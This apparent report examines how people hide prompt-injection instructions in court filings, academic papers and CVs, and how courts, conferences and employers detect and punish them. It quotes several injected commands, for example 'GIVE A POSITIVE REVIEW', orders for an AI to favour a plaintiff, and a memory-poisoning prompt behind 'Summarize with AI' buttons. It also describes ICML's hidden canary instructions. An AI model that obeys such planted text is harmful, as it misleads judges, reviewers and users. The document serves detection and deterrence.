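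The wording of hidden text can be strong evidence of motive. File-conversion software may leave behind a stray watermark, but it is very unlikely to produce a sentence telling an AI reviewer to recommend acceptance. *PhantomLint* describes a preprint with a different kind of hidden instruction, which asked AI reviewers to include the phrase "methodically considered" so that its authors could tell if a reviewer had used AI. ICML's organisers have planted hidden text for the same reason, and an institution that scans carelessly could blame authors for it.

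Two court cases from 2026 show that who hid a command and why they did it are separate questions. In Brazil's Supreme Court, a lawyer admitted using a hidden command and blamed "anguish", so nobody had to prove who had written it (Macia, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, 2026). In the Connecticut case, the judge could quote the white text directly from the filing, but still ordered the plaintiff to explain himself and held a hearing. The plaintiff said he had meant to audit the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), which left only his motive in dispute. An innocent audit was hard to believe because the hidden text was an instruction for any AI model to agree with his filing, and he hid more text in later documents after the judge had challenged him. The judge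 called his conduct "serious litigation abuse" and took away his right to file electronically, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026).

An institution can avoid some of these questions by making people responsible for everything in the files they submit, whoever put it there. This gives authors a reason to check their templates and their co-authors' work, but it also catches people who didn't know the text was there. The rule is fair enough if they just have to submit a clean copy. Before banning an author, a conference should have evidence that the author hid the text or knew about it, and meant it to influence the review.

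## What happened when courts punished hidden instructions in filings?

Judges in Brazil and Connecticut have had to decide who hid instructions in filings, and why. In 2026 they fined lawyers, reported them to their professional bodies and barred one litigant from filing electronically. Most known cases are Brazilian.

### The first fine

On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the northern Brazilian state of Pará, ruled on a claim for severance pay, overtime and hazard pay, which the claimant's lawyers had valued at R$842,500.87 (roughly $160,000). Their petition contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, whatever other command the system received. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* quotes the ruling at length and calls it Brazil's first public precedent for punishing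 lawyers over prompt injection.

Defendants contest petitions, so the most likely target was an AI tool used by the employer's lawyers. The hidden instruction could not have worked on them, because the employer never responded to the claim. It probably wouldn't have had much effect on an AI system used by the court either, since it didn't specify an outcome.

The judge fined the two lawyers about R$84,250, which was 10% of the case value, and made them jointly liable for the fine. The law allowed up to 20%. He considered the seriousness of the act, the lack of actual harm, and the need for a penalty large enough to deter others. He also held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not the command worked.

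Brazil's code of civil procedure normally exempts lawyers from this kind of fine and leaves their discipline to the bar. The judge decided that the exemption protects lawyers' independence in representing clients, and that a lawyer who becomes an "agent of sabotage" loses it. He added that the client had no technical knowledge and did not help draft the petition. This reasoning penalizes the people who could have chosen not to hide the instructions. But if appeal courts read the exemption more broadly, lawyers will face discipline only from the bar.

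Accounts of how the court found the text differ. Sagin writes that the judge noticed something odd about the document's formatting. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, credits Galileu, a generative AI tool that Brazil's labour courts use to help draft rulings. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* also credits the court's AI. Galileu may have raised an alert, which the judge then confirmed by changing the text's colour. Every labour court in the country has a detector if Galileu can detect hidden text reliably, but most courts would probably have missed this text if finding it took an observant judge.

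The lawyers publicly disputed the fine, saying they had meant to "protect the client from AI itself", according to *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the wording of their hidden instruction, which asked the AI to do a poor job for the other side. Someone worried about careless software would have asked it to read the petition accurately.

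### Other courts find hidden text

A São Paulo court found its first known case the same month, in a petition a lawyer had filed against a bank in 2025. The hidden text asked any AI agent to grant free legal aid and any urgent relief requested, and to summon the bank, on the grounds that all the documents were present. A busy court might use AI for routine early decisions like these, so this instruction had a better chance of working than the one in Parauapebas. Brazilian rules require a person to review AI output, but a judge approving dozens of routine drafts might not look closely at each one.

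The São Paulo court said it had found the text with its own AI tools, under human supervision. The lawyer's firm told Tavares that it was investigating internally because many people worked on its filings. *CNJ aprova orientações para combater comandos ocultos à IA em petições* (Macia, 2026) reports that the court had searched for the trick and found the lawyer using the same command in several cases in the Campinas district. The court imposed a fine of ten times the monthly minimum wage, or R$16,210, and reported the lawyer to the bar. If that fine covered ten filings, it came to only R$1,621 for each.

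In Minas Gerais, lawyers for the opposing party, Banco BMG, found a hidden command on all 20 pages of an appeal and told the court. The command was for a chatbot to make any summary favour the plaintiff over the bank, so it could have misled the bank's lawyers as well as the court's staff if they had relied on a chatbot's summary. On 29 May a judge imposed a fine of about R$8,100. Tavares reports that the plaintiff's lawyer has to pay it, while Macia reports that the judge fined the plaintiff for what the lawyer did. If Macia is right, the fine gives lawyers very little reason to stop hiding such commands, and it may punish a client who knew nothing about the text.

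The next known fine was larger, with a judge in the state of Paraíba imposing penalties totalling R$32,800 on a lawyer in June for hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026).

### Guidance and detection tools

On 9 June, the National Justice Council, which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, approved technical guidance on prompt injection and sent it to every court. Rodrigo Badaró, the council member responsible, argued that courts should treat attacks on AI systems as an ordinary information security problem. The guidance is advice to judges, but Badaró left open the possibility of binding rules later.

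Some state courts had already started to address the problem. Sagin describes a 2025 note from the court of Rondônia that recommends keeping logs of AI use, testing systems for vulnerabilities before approving them, having experts examine suspicious documents and converting files to plain text. Conversion makes white text visible to anyone who reads the converted file, but a model still receives the instruction, so converting files protects a court only if someone also reads or filters them.

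In a technical note, the Minas Gerais courts' intelligence centre, CIJMG (2026), treats hiding a command in a filing as a form of procedural fraud, and failing to check for precedents invented by AI tools as negligence. The Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre (2026) adopted the note in July, in *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026*, along with a federal court's security protocol against prompt injection.

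Guidance does not guarantee that courts have working filters. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso bar, found no public evidence that his state's system, LexIA, separates visible from invisible text. He thinks most Brazilian courts rely on human review, logs and staff training. He also says lawyers can check a PDF in about five seconds by copying all its text and pasting it into a plain text editor, where white text turns black.

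Brazil has another advantage in detection. By 2023 the National Justice Council's central repository, Codex, held about 3.6 billion court documents as plain text. Sagin expects any future audit to find hidden commands there easily. Plain text does not record which words were white, so an auditor would have to search for phrases addressed to AI systems and then open the original files. Even so, a lawyer who hides a command today could be caught by a search years later, as the discovery of the 2025 petition in São Paulo shows.

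### The higher courts

The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional questions, opened an internal inquiry on 20 May into attempts by lawyers and law firms to manipulate its systems. Bonin (2026) reports in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* that the court had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by 11 November. One filing, from a murder case, contained a command for any AI system reading it to accept the defence's arguments. The matter went to federal prosecutors and the Paraíba bar.

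The Supreme Court detected its first case in September. Its technology office alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin to two identical hidden passages in an appeal, each more than 400 words long. They contained arguments for the lawyer's client, a public servant whose appointment a lower court had annulled, and a suggested outcome. Macia reports that the lawyer took personal responsibility, said the client had not known, and explained that lower courts had failed to consider the issue. Zanin said he does not use AI in his analysis. On 25 September he and Alexandre de Moraes voted for a fine of R$3,242, twice the monthly minimum wage.

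Five days later Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000. The court's technical staff had found that a filing for a man accused over the 8 January 2023 attacks on government buildings in Brasília contained an instruction to deny all GPT commands. The instruction might have made a badly protected system refuse to work, but it did not ask for a ruling in the client's favour. *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) reports the lawyer's defence that another lawyer had written the document and he had only filed it. The fined lawyer has since appealed, according to RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026).

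The defence may be true, since a lawyer who signs a filing without opening it in a text editor wouldn't see the command. But the judge in Parauapebas had already held that whoever signs a petition is wholly responsible for its contents, and checking for hidden text takes five seconds, so the burden is fairly light. Holding lawyers to that standard seems reasonable when the penalty is a modest fine.

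The fines in these cases range from R$3,242 to about R$84,250, a 26-fold difference for broadly similar acts. The first court to punish hidden instructions imposed the largest fine, and the country's highest court proposed the smallest. A lawyer could not have predicted the size of a fine from these cases.

### The Connecticut case

In the American case, Judge Walter Spader was reading printed filings in a lawsuit against a weight-loss surgery company in late July 2026 when he noticed unusual stretches of white space. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), the gaps contained tiny white text with instructions for any AI model to agree with the plaintiff, who was representing himself, and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling against him as a mistake that needed fixing.

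Spader found the hidden text by eye, without software. A slightly more careful person would have avoided discovery by squeezing the white text between existing lines or into a margin, where it leaves no visible gap. The Brazilian tools are therefore a better model for other courts than relying on someone to notice the text.

On 31 July Spader ordered the plaintiff to explain himself, warned him about concealed text and set a hearing for 4 August. The plaintiff hid a joke in his next filing. On the morning of the hearing he hid a greeting in one document and a link to a cartoon clip in another. None of these later messages contained an instruction to an AI system. The warning may have stopped him from trying to manipulate AI systems, even though he kept hiding text, but one man's behaviour is too little evidence to tell.

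He defended the instruction as an audit of the court's AI prompted by one-word orders, and the later messages as a joke. He told Koebler that either the court had no AI system and nobody would ever find the text, or it had one and the audit would reveal it. This leaves out Spader's worry that an AI tool used by the court, its staff or the opposing lawyers would follow the instruction without its user noticing. An honest audit could have asked the AI to include a harmless code word.

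The court uses AI for some work, but not to review filings, so the instruction could not have influenced its ruling. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes Spader's statement that he used Google's Gemini to translate the Parauapebas ruling and another AI tool to check legal authorities. The company's lawyers might also have put the filing through a model, so the instruction had a small chance of doing some damage.

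Connecticut had recently adopted a rule on AI in court filings, but the rule deals with unreliable output and doesn't mention hidden instructions. Spader found no American decision on the subject. He relied on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings and cited the Brazilian ruling in support. On 6 August, 13 days after the first filing, he took away the plaintiff's right to file electronically. The plaintiff must now file every document on paper at the clerk's office, but his lawsuit continues.

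Spader called this the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct. The order hardens the court against hidden text as much as it punishes the plaintiff, because white text disappears when printed on white paper and does not reappear if the court later scans the page. It therefore works even if the plaintiff doesn't mind the trips to the courthouse, which is useful against someone who has no law licence to lose and has already ignored a warning.

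### What a fine of 10% deters

A fine set as a percentage of the case value rises with the stakes, so the value cancels out of the deterrence condition. Call the case value *V*, the increase in the chance of winning *d*, and the certainty of punishment *p*. Suppose that winning brings an award equal to the full case value, and that hiding the text costs nothing. The trick is then worth *d* × *V* to someone who keeps the whole award, and the expected fine is *p* × 0.1 × *V*. The fine deters that person only if

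*p* ≥ 10*d*

A lawyer working for 30% of the award gains only 0.3 × *d* × *V*, so the condition becomes

*p* ≥ 3*d*

| Increase in the chance of winning | Certainty needed to deter someone who keeps the whole award | Certainty needed to deter a lawyer on a 30% fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 10% | 3% |
| 5 points | 50% | 15% |
| 10 points | 100% | 30% |
| 20 points | Impossible | 60% |
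| 35 points | Impossible | Impossible |

The fine is much more effective against the lawyer, who would pay all of it but receive less than a third of the award. If the client really had to pay the Minas Gerais fine, a lawyer who did the same thing would share the gain without paying any of the fine. Raising the fine to the legal maximum of 20% would halve every figure in the table.

The calculation probably overstates the certainty needed in many cases, because claimants often ask for more than they will get. The Parauapebas judge, for example, granted the claims only in part. Inflating a claim also raises the possible fine. If a winning claimant can expect half the case value, the conditions fall to 5*d* and 1.5*d*.

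Nobody has measured *d* for court filings. It is zero if no AI system reads the document, and probably small if a judge reads the whole filing before deciding. It could be much larger for routine requests that courts handle in bulk. Techdirt mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some AI models pointed out the hidden text and others did not, so *d* also depends on which model the reader uses.

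A flat fine deters less as the value of the case rises. In a case worth R$842,500, a 30% fee would be R$252,750. A R$5,000 fine is about 2% of that, so even certain punishment would not deter a trick that raised the chance of winning by more than two percentage points. In a case worth R$20,000, the fee would be R$6,000, and a 12% chance of the same fine would be enough to deter a trick that added ten points. If lawyers had nothing else to lose, the Supreme Court's fines would therefore be adequate for small claims and far too low for large ones.

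### Suspension and reputation

Lawyers can usually be suspended as well as fined. Macia reports that one of the lawyers in Pará was fined and had her registration suspended. In July the head of the Paraíba bar suspended two lawyers over hidden commands, according to PB Agora's *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA* (2026).

Suppose a lawyer earns R$15,000 a month and expects a six-month suspension, which would cost R$90,000. That is more than the Parauapebas fine. If the trick adds five percentage points to the chance of winning a case worth R$842,500, the lawyer on a 30% fee gains about R$12,600 on average. The suspension changes the certainty needed to prevent this:

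| Fine | Fine alone | Fine and suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the case value | 15% | 7% |
| R$5,000 | Impossible | 13% |

The small fine backed by a suspension deters slightly better than the large fine alone. Lost clients would add to the effect. National media named several of these lawyers, and prospective clients who search for them may find the stories.

These losses are less predictable than a fine. Both Supreme Court cases were referred to the bar and to federal prosecutors, but a referral adds to the expected sanction only if somebody acts on it. Criminal punishment is especially doubtful. Some Brazilian scholars would apply the offence of procedural fraud, which carries three months to two years of detention, but Sagin calls this controversial. The offence covers tampering with a place, a thing or a person to mislead a judge or court expert, and prosecutors would have to show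 that a message to software fits that definition.

Suspending a lawyer before the investigation ends, as the Paraíba bar did, protects clients and courts in the meantime but may take away an innocent person's income. A bar could reduce this risk by starting with a short suspension and imposing a long one only if it can show that the lawyer knew about the hidden instructions.

### What the counts cannot show

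By 1 November, the television programme *Fantástico* had counted 83 Brazilian cases of fraudulent commands in state courts, the Superior Court of Justice and the Supreme Court. Some of the Superior Court's 40 filings may be among these 83 cases, so the two figures cannot be added together.

There was one publicised fine in May, and there were 83 known cases in November. The increase doesn't establish whether punishment failed, because courts had also begun to search for hidden text and were finding it in old filings as well as new ones. News coverage could have taught the trick to some lawyers while frightening others away from it, so attempts may have risen or fallen over those six months.

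The count also doesn't show how likely punishment is. If courts caught half of all attempts, there were 166 and the risk was high, but if they caught one in 100, there were 8,300. At that lower rate, a fine of 10% would deter a lawyer on a 30% fee only from tricks that raised the chance of winning by less than a third of a percentage point. Even these calculations assume that courts punished every attempt they caught. Lawyers who hid their text well enough are missing from the record, so the known cases probably make manipulators look clumsier than they are.

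There is no comparison group either, because the Parauapebas fine was national news and the National Justice Council sent its guidance to every court at once, so no similar set of lawyers remained unaware of the risk. The research on certainty gives some reason to expect that better detection deterred some lawyers, but the court record does not show whether it did.

Researchers could learn much more by running the same scanner over a random sample of existing Brazilian filings from before and after 12 May 2026, and sorting the results by filing date instead of discovery date. This would remove the effect of courts looking harder, since the scanner would treat old and new filings alike. A fall in the share of filings with hidden commands would be the first real evidence that the penalties worked, although it could also mean that lawyers had found better ways to hide the commands or had concluded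 that they were useless.

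## How have conferences and employers dealt with hidden instructions?

Academic conferences and publishers had to deal with hidden instructions about ten months before the first Brazilian fine. They usually can't fine anyone, but they can refuse to publish a paper that took months to write. Employers have more trouble finding a penalty that matters to a job applicant.

### The arXiv manuscripts

On 1 July 2025 the news magazine Nikkei Asia reported hidden instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before peer review. Nair (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Academic Papers*, writes that the papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and that one instruction became visible when a reporter selected all the text in a paper.

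The psychologist Zhicheng Lin then searched arXiv for phrases such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW" and found 18 papers, as he reports in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*. Ten contained a demand for a positive review, three told the AI system to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined the whole review, with four strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention, such as the formatting of figures. Many of the prompts were identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

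Eighteen is a minimum, because authors can hide an instruction in the version they submit and delete it before posting the paper publicly. The research-integrity investigator Nick Brown later found a preprint with an instruction in tiny type, coloured to match a graph. The journal version did not contain it, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026).

After Nikkei exposed the arXiv papers, one author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended the prompt as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". The South Korean university KAIST said it had not known about the practice and did not tolerate it, and at least one paper was due for withdrawal. Another author, whose paper a conference had rejected over a hidden prompt, told the Blog of the APA (2025) that hiding the prompt was like putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals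 it. This author had added the prompt without asking the co-authors.

Lin rejects this defence, arguing that a real trap would not benefit the person who set it. An author who only wanted to expose AI use could have told the model to review a completely different paper. A demand for praise serves the author and also makes a poor trap, because the review it produces is hard to tell apart from any other enthusiastic review.

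### Penalties for authors

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned about hidden prompts after it had chosen its papers for 2025. It ruled that hiding a prompt to get a favourable review is scientific misconduct, even though its reviewers were not allowed to use AI to write reviews. ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares this to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it. The Brazilian judge in Parauapebas reasoned similarly when he imposed a punishment for an instruction that had not worked.

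ICML found a handful of hidden prompts in papers it had already accepted. It reported the authors to its board but did not reject the papers, because the conference was a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. This was considerate, but it let them keep the acceptances they had tried to get by cheating.

The rules for 2026 are much harsher. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference can reject every submission by an author if one of their papers contains prompt injection, even if some of the paper's authors didn't know about it. ICML also records the names of people who break its ethics rules and may give them to other conferences and journals that ask.

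Under ICML's rule, a professor with eight submissions could lose all of them over a hidden prompt that a student added to one. This gives the professor a strong reason to check the files, which takes seconds. But rejecting the other seven papers would also punish the professor's co-authors, who may never have met the student. The rule allows this penalty but doesn't require it, so ICML could reserve it for people who knew about the prompt.

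Journals can punish authors even after publication. In November 2026 Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the authors had confirmed adding a hidden AI prompt to a revised version, in white one-point type within the data availability statement. In July 2025 Lin had found no such prompts in published papers, but this one got past the journal's reviewers and production staff. A marketing professor at another university drew attention to it.

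A safer option for authors who fear these penalties is to reword a paper's abstract to appeal to AI reviewers without changing the science. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that this took about five minutes and $1 per paper, and that authors don't need to know which model the reviewer uses. The strongest version raised ratings by 1.31 points out of ten with one model and 0.88 with another. It succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI reviewer had first recommended rejection.

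ICML defines prompt injection as inserting specially crafted text to manipulate a language model. This could arguably include an abstract reworded for that purpose, but the rewording would look like ordinary editing, and the committee would have to prove why the author chose those words. Penalties for hidden text may therefore push some authors towards rewording, which is harder to punish.

### How ICML caught its reviewers

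In 2026 ICML's organisers put hidden instructions of their own into every submission to catch reviewers who used AI after promising not to. The results don't measure how many authors tried to manipulate a review.

ICML had two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. Researchers disagree about AI in peer review, so ICML asked reviewers which policy they preferred. It applied the ban only to those who chose it or said they would accept either policy.

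The organisers outline the detection method in a March blog post, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and randomly chose two for each paper. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the paper to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, both phrases would usually appear. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

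The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2025). Because the organisers chose the phrases at random, it needs no assumptions about how people write, unlike most detectors of AI writing, which have to judge whether a text sounds human. If a human reviewer happens to use ten of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that these include both of the phrases chosen for that paper is about one in 300 million.

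ICML calculated a 0.0001 probability that coincidence would cause even one false flag among all the reviews by people under the ban. By comparison, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest reviews would have accused hundreds of people. The calculation doesn't cover reviewers who might have noticed the instruction and quoted it in a complaint, so a person also checked every flagged review.

ICML's organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. They deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the conference's pool because more than half of their reviews showed AI use. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, which belonged to 398 of the 506 reviewers. The other 108 were not the designated reviewer for any active submission, so ICML rejected no papers because of them.

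Many others probably broke the ban without being caught. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey that 1,486 people answered after the reviews, in which 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. If half of the conference's more than 17,000 reviewers were under the ban and the respondents were typical, about 1,900 broke the rule and ICML caught roughly a quarter of them. Some of the rest may have asked a chatbot to explain a method and then written the review themselves, which would have left no trace.

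In the same research, ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies, and the policy made almost no difference to scores or final decisions. This doesn't show that AI-written reviews are harmless, since many reviewers under the ban used AI too. But it does mean that the broken promise justifies the penalty better than any measured harm to the results.

### Why the penalty had force

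Reviewers are unpaid volunteers, so a conference normally has little to threaten them with. Deleting a review doesn't hurt the reviewer, who may even welcome removal from the pool. ICML solved this by requiring each paper's authors to nominate a qualified reviewer who benefits from the system. Its *LLM Policy* warned reviewers that breaking the rules could get their own submissions rejected.

Suppose a reviewer saves ten hours by using AI, and losing a paper is as bad for them as 100 hours of extra work, mostly because of the delay. A 10% chance of getting caught is then enough to cancel out the benefit of cheating. If ICML really caught a quarter of the people who broke the ban, a penalty equivalent to 40 hours of work would have been enough.

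More than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers under the ban broke it. They may have thought the chance of detection was close to zero, as it usually had been. The 497 rejections should have changed that belief, so repeating the anonymous survey in 2027 would test the threat of rejection better than the 2026 figures do.

The penalty also fell on co-authors who had done nothing wrong. In principle, co-authors can protect themselves and help prevent misconduct by nominating a reliable reviewer. But a first-year student whose supervisor volunteers to review has little control over how the supervisor does it, and may need the paper far more than the supervisor does.

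### Objections to the trap

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, adopted a similar method later in 2026, after Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, shared the details. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports complaints from NeurIPS reviewers.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that a trap "that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Shah replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated text. Both may be right, since an author who has received a careless AI review will probably welcome the trap and a careful reviewer may resent it. Shah ran the ICML operation, so his impression of its popularity is weaker evidence than a survey would be.

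Auer's other, more practical objection is that reviewers who find the hidden text may wrongly penalise the paper for it. He sometimes converts papers to Word files, which makes some hidden text visible. When he found an instruction in the first paper he was reviewing for NeurIPS, he assumed that its authors had put it there and recommended rejection. He changed his recommendation only after finding similar text in a second paper and reading an online discussion. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The organisers said they were writing to every reviewer who reported a prompt, asking them not to penalise the paper, but these messages don't reach reviewers who mark a paper down without reporting the prompt.

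A conference could avoid most of this harm by telling all reviewers in advance that the organisers may add hidden text to papers, and that reviewers should report suspicious instructions without lowering the paper's score. It would not have to reveal the wording.

Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. She is right, because catching careless reviewers doesn't increase the supply of careful ones. ICML had to find replacements for many of the reviews it deleted.

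### Can the trap keep working?

ICML's organisers acknowledge that the trap is easy to avoid. A reviewer can find and delete the instruction, or reword the AI system's answer. The trap was public knowledge for almost the entire review period but still caught 506 people, probably because most of them hadn't heard about it or didn't bother to check. After the publicity about the rejected papers, fewer reviewers will be so careless.

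NeurIPS refused to discuss its prompts for this reason. Organisers can also change how they hide the text, and Rao and colleagues tested several methods against reviewers who tried to defeat them. A trap that reviewers know about still makes cheating less convenient, but deleting one instruction takes a minute or two, so the inconvenience will discourage only people who wanted to avoid all effort.

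Better AI models are a more serious threat to the method. The trap is a prompt injection, so it works only if the reviewer's model follows instructions in the document, and developers are training their models not to. If the rate at which models follow them fell from 80% to 8%, ICML would catch a tenth as many of the same reviewers. A model might also warn the reviewer about the hidden text.

The risk of false accusation would not rise, because it depends on the random choice of phrases. Finding the phrases in a review would still be strong evidence, but their absence would mean very little. Conferences would then have to rely on other evidence, such as a reviewer's inability to answer questions about the review. The same improvement in models would also make authors' hidden prompts less effective at manipulating reviews.

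For now, conferences can use both kinds of protection if they scan each submission for hidden text, keep the original as evidence, remove the hidden text, and only then add their own instruction.

### How common is hidden text in CVs?

Estimates of how common hidden instructions are in job applications vary widely. Entrepreneur relays one figure from the staffing firm ManpowerGroup and another from Greenhouse, whose hiring software processes about 300 million CVs a year. Both companies gave their figures to the New York Times. Fortune (2025) reports a Greenhouse survey of job seekers, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Survey* gives its sample size.

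| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' study of hireEZ data | CVs with hidden text apparently meant to influence screening | About 1% |
| Greenhouse, first half of 2025 | CVs containing white text | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup | CVs with hidden text, among those it scans with AI | About 10% |
| Greenhouse survey | American job seekers who say they have hidden text from human readers to get past AI filters | 41% of 1,200 |

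Some of the difference arises because the survey counts people while the scans count documents. Someone who tried the trick in one of 40 applications would count fully in the survey, but a scan would find it in only one of their 40 CVs. Some respondents may also have been thinking of ordinary keywords in visible text. ManpowerGroup's figure may include harmless leftovers from templates, which the hireEZ scanner tries to exclude. The 1% figures are the better guide to how many flagged CVs an employer can expect.

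Instructions to an AI system are rarer still. They made up 9.5% of the manipulation that Zhang and colleagues found in their more recent set of CVs, or about one CV in 900. Some applicants were already hiding lists of skills in 2019, before employers commonly used language models.

In the older and larger set, the share of CVs with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers learned about the trick. That would be a sign of deterrence, but the share could also have fallen because applicants hid the text better.

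Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025, apparently in the number of manipulated CVs on one hireEZ product. The share of CVs on that product that were manipulated fell from around 1.5% to 1% over the same period, so if the sevenfold figure is a count, the total number of CVs must have grown about tenfold.

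### Removing the text or rejecting the applicant

An employer that finds hidden text can delete it and assess the rest of the CV, reject the applicant, or refuse to consider that person again. In *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms*, Rumage (2025) reports recruiters' warnings that hidden text can eliminate a candidate. Employers seldom publish such decisions, so nobody knows how often they eliminate candidates for this reason. Hiring companies are also updating their software to detect hidden text, and hireEZ now uses both detectors from the study.

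Deleting hidden text protects the employer's decision with almost no effort, but it gives applicants no reason to stop. Suppose an honest application has a 2% chance of leading to an interview, and hidden text raises this to 3% at employers that don't scan for it. An applicant who sends the same CV to many employers still has a 2% chance at those that scan and delete the text.

| Share of employers that scan | Average chance of an interview if they delete the text | Average chance if they reject the applicant |
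|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 33% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 0% |

Hiding instructions in a job application stops being worthwhile once a third of employers scan for them and reject the applicants who use them. If employers only delete the instructions, hiding them remains worthwhile until every employer scans. An employer that rejects these applicants therefore helps other employers, including those with no scanner, but gets little of that benefit itself.

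An employer may have its own reasons to punish applicants who hide text in their applications. A person who hides a false qualification may lie about other things, and an employer that silently deletes the text loses a warning about someone who might handle its money. Recruiters quoted by People Matters also mention fairness to candidates who followed the normal process. No scanner finds everything, so an employer also gains if fear of rejection discourages tricks its scanner would miss.

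Employers also have a good reason to stay silent about how they handle hidden text. Applicants who don't know that an employer deletes white text may keep using a trick that no longer works. If the employer announces that it rejects people for hidden text, some applicants may instead put false skills in the visible part of the CV, where the employer would have to check them.

Rejection can also be unfair, because, as Kingery notes, some applicants may have used templates without knowing that they contained hidden text. The employer can avoid most unfair rejections by deleting the hidden text from every CV, choosing whom to interview from the cleaned versions, and asking for an explanation only from flagged applicants who make the shortlist. With 2,000 applicants and ten interviews, about 20 CVs would be flagged, and probably at most one of those applicants would reach the shortlist. The employer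 could then ask whether that person has the skills listed in the hidden text.

### Why conferences can punish more effectively

Researchers have far more reason to be careful than job applicants do. They submit to the same few conferences for years under their own names, ICML can tell other organisers about someone who cheats, and a researcher who is caught may lose a paper, or even eight. A job applicant may never deal with the employer again. An applicant who had a 2% chance of an interview loses only that chance if the employer rejects them, may not learn why, and could get a job if the hidden instructions work.

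Conferences and employers can both scan documents with little effort, but investigating what a scan finds takes much more. ICML's organisers could check all 795 flagged reviews by hand, which would take about 130 hours at ten minutes each. If Greenhouse found hidden text in 1% of 300 million CVs, checking those 3 million at the same speed would take 500,000 hours.

Hiring platforms share one of the conferences' advantages, because they may see the same applicant at many employers. A platform could mark the account of an applicant flagged for hidden instructions and warn every employer that uses its software. This penalty would be much harsher than a single rejection, and far too harsh to impose automatically. If 14% of the flags were wrong, as with hireEZ's scanner, three million flagged CVs would include about 420,000 honest ones.

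A platform could instead email each flagged applicant to say that it has removed hidden text from the CV and will check their later applications. Someone with a faulty template could then fix it, and someone who hid the text deliberately would learn that the platform had noticed.

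## Can penalties work against anonymous manipulators?

A hiring platform can at least mark an applicant's account, but a search service that summarises web pages may have no account to mark and may not know who wrote the text that misled it.

Suppose the service detects 90% of the pages that people plant to manipulate it, identifies the person behind 5% of those, and punishes half of the people it identifies. The chance of punishment is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.25%, so a $50,000 fine amounts to an expected penalty of only $1,125. Detecting every page would raise the chance to 2.5%, while identifying the person behind 20% of detected pages instead of 5% would raise it to 9%. Better detection would help the service remove planted pages, but it would add little deterrence.

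### Is the manipulator really anonymous?

An institution should check a figure like 5% before giving up on penalties, because text that promotes something has to name it. Microsoft (2026) found many examples of such text behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons that some companies put on their websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants now store facts and preferences for later conversations, so one click could affect what an assistant recommends weeks later.

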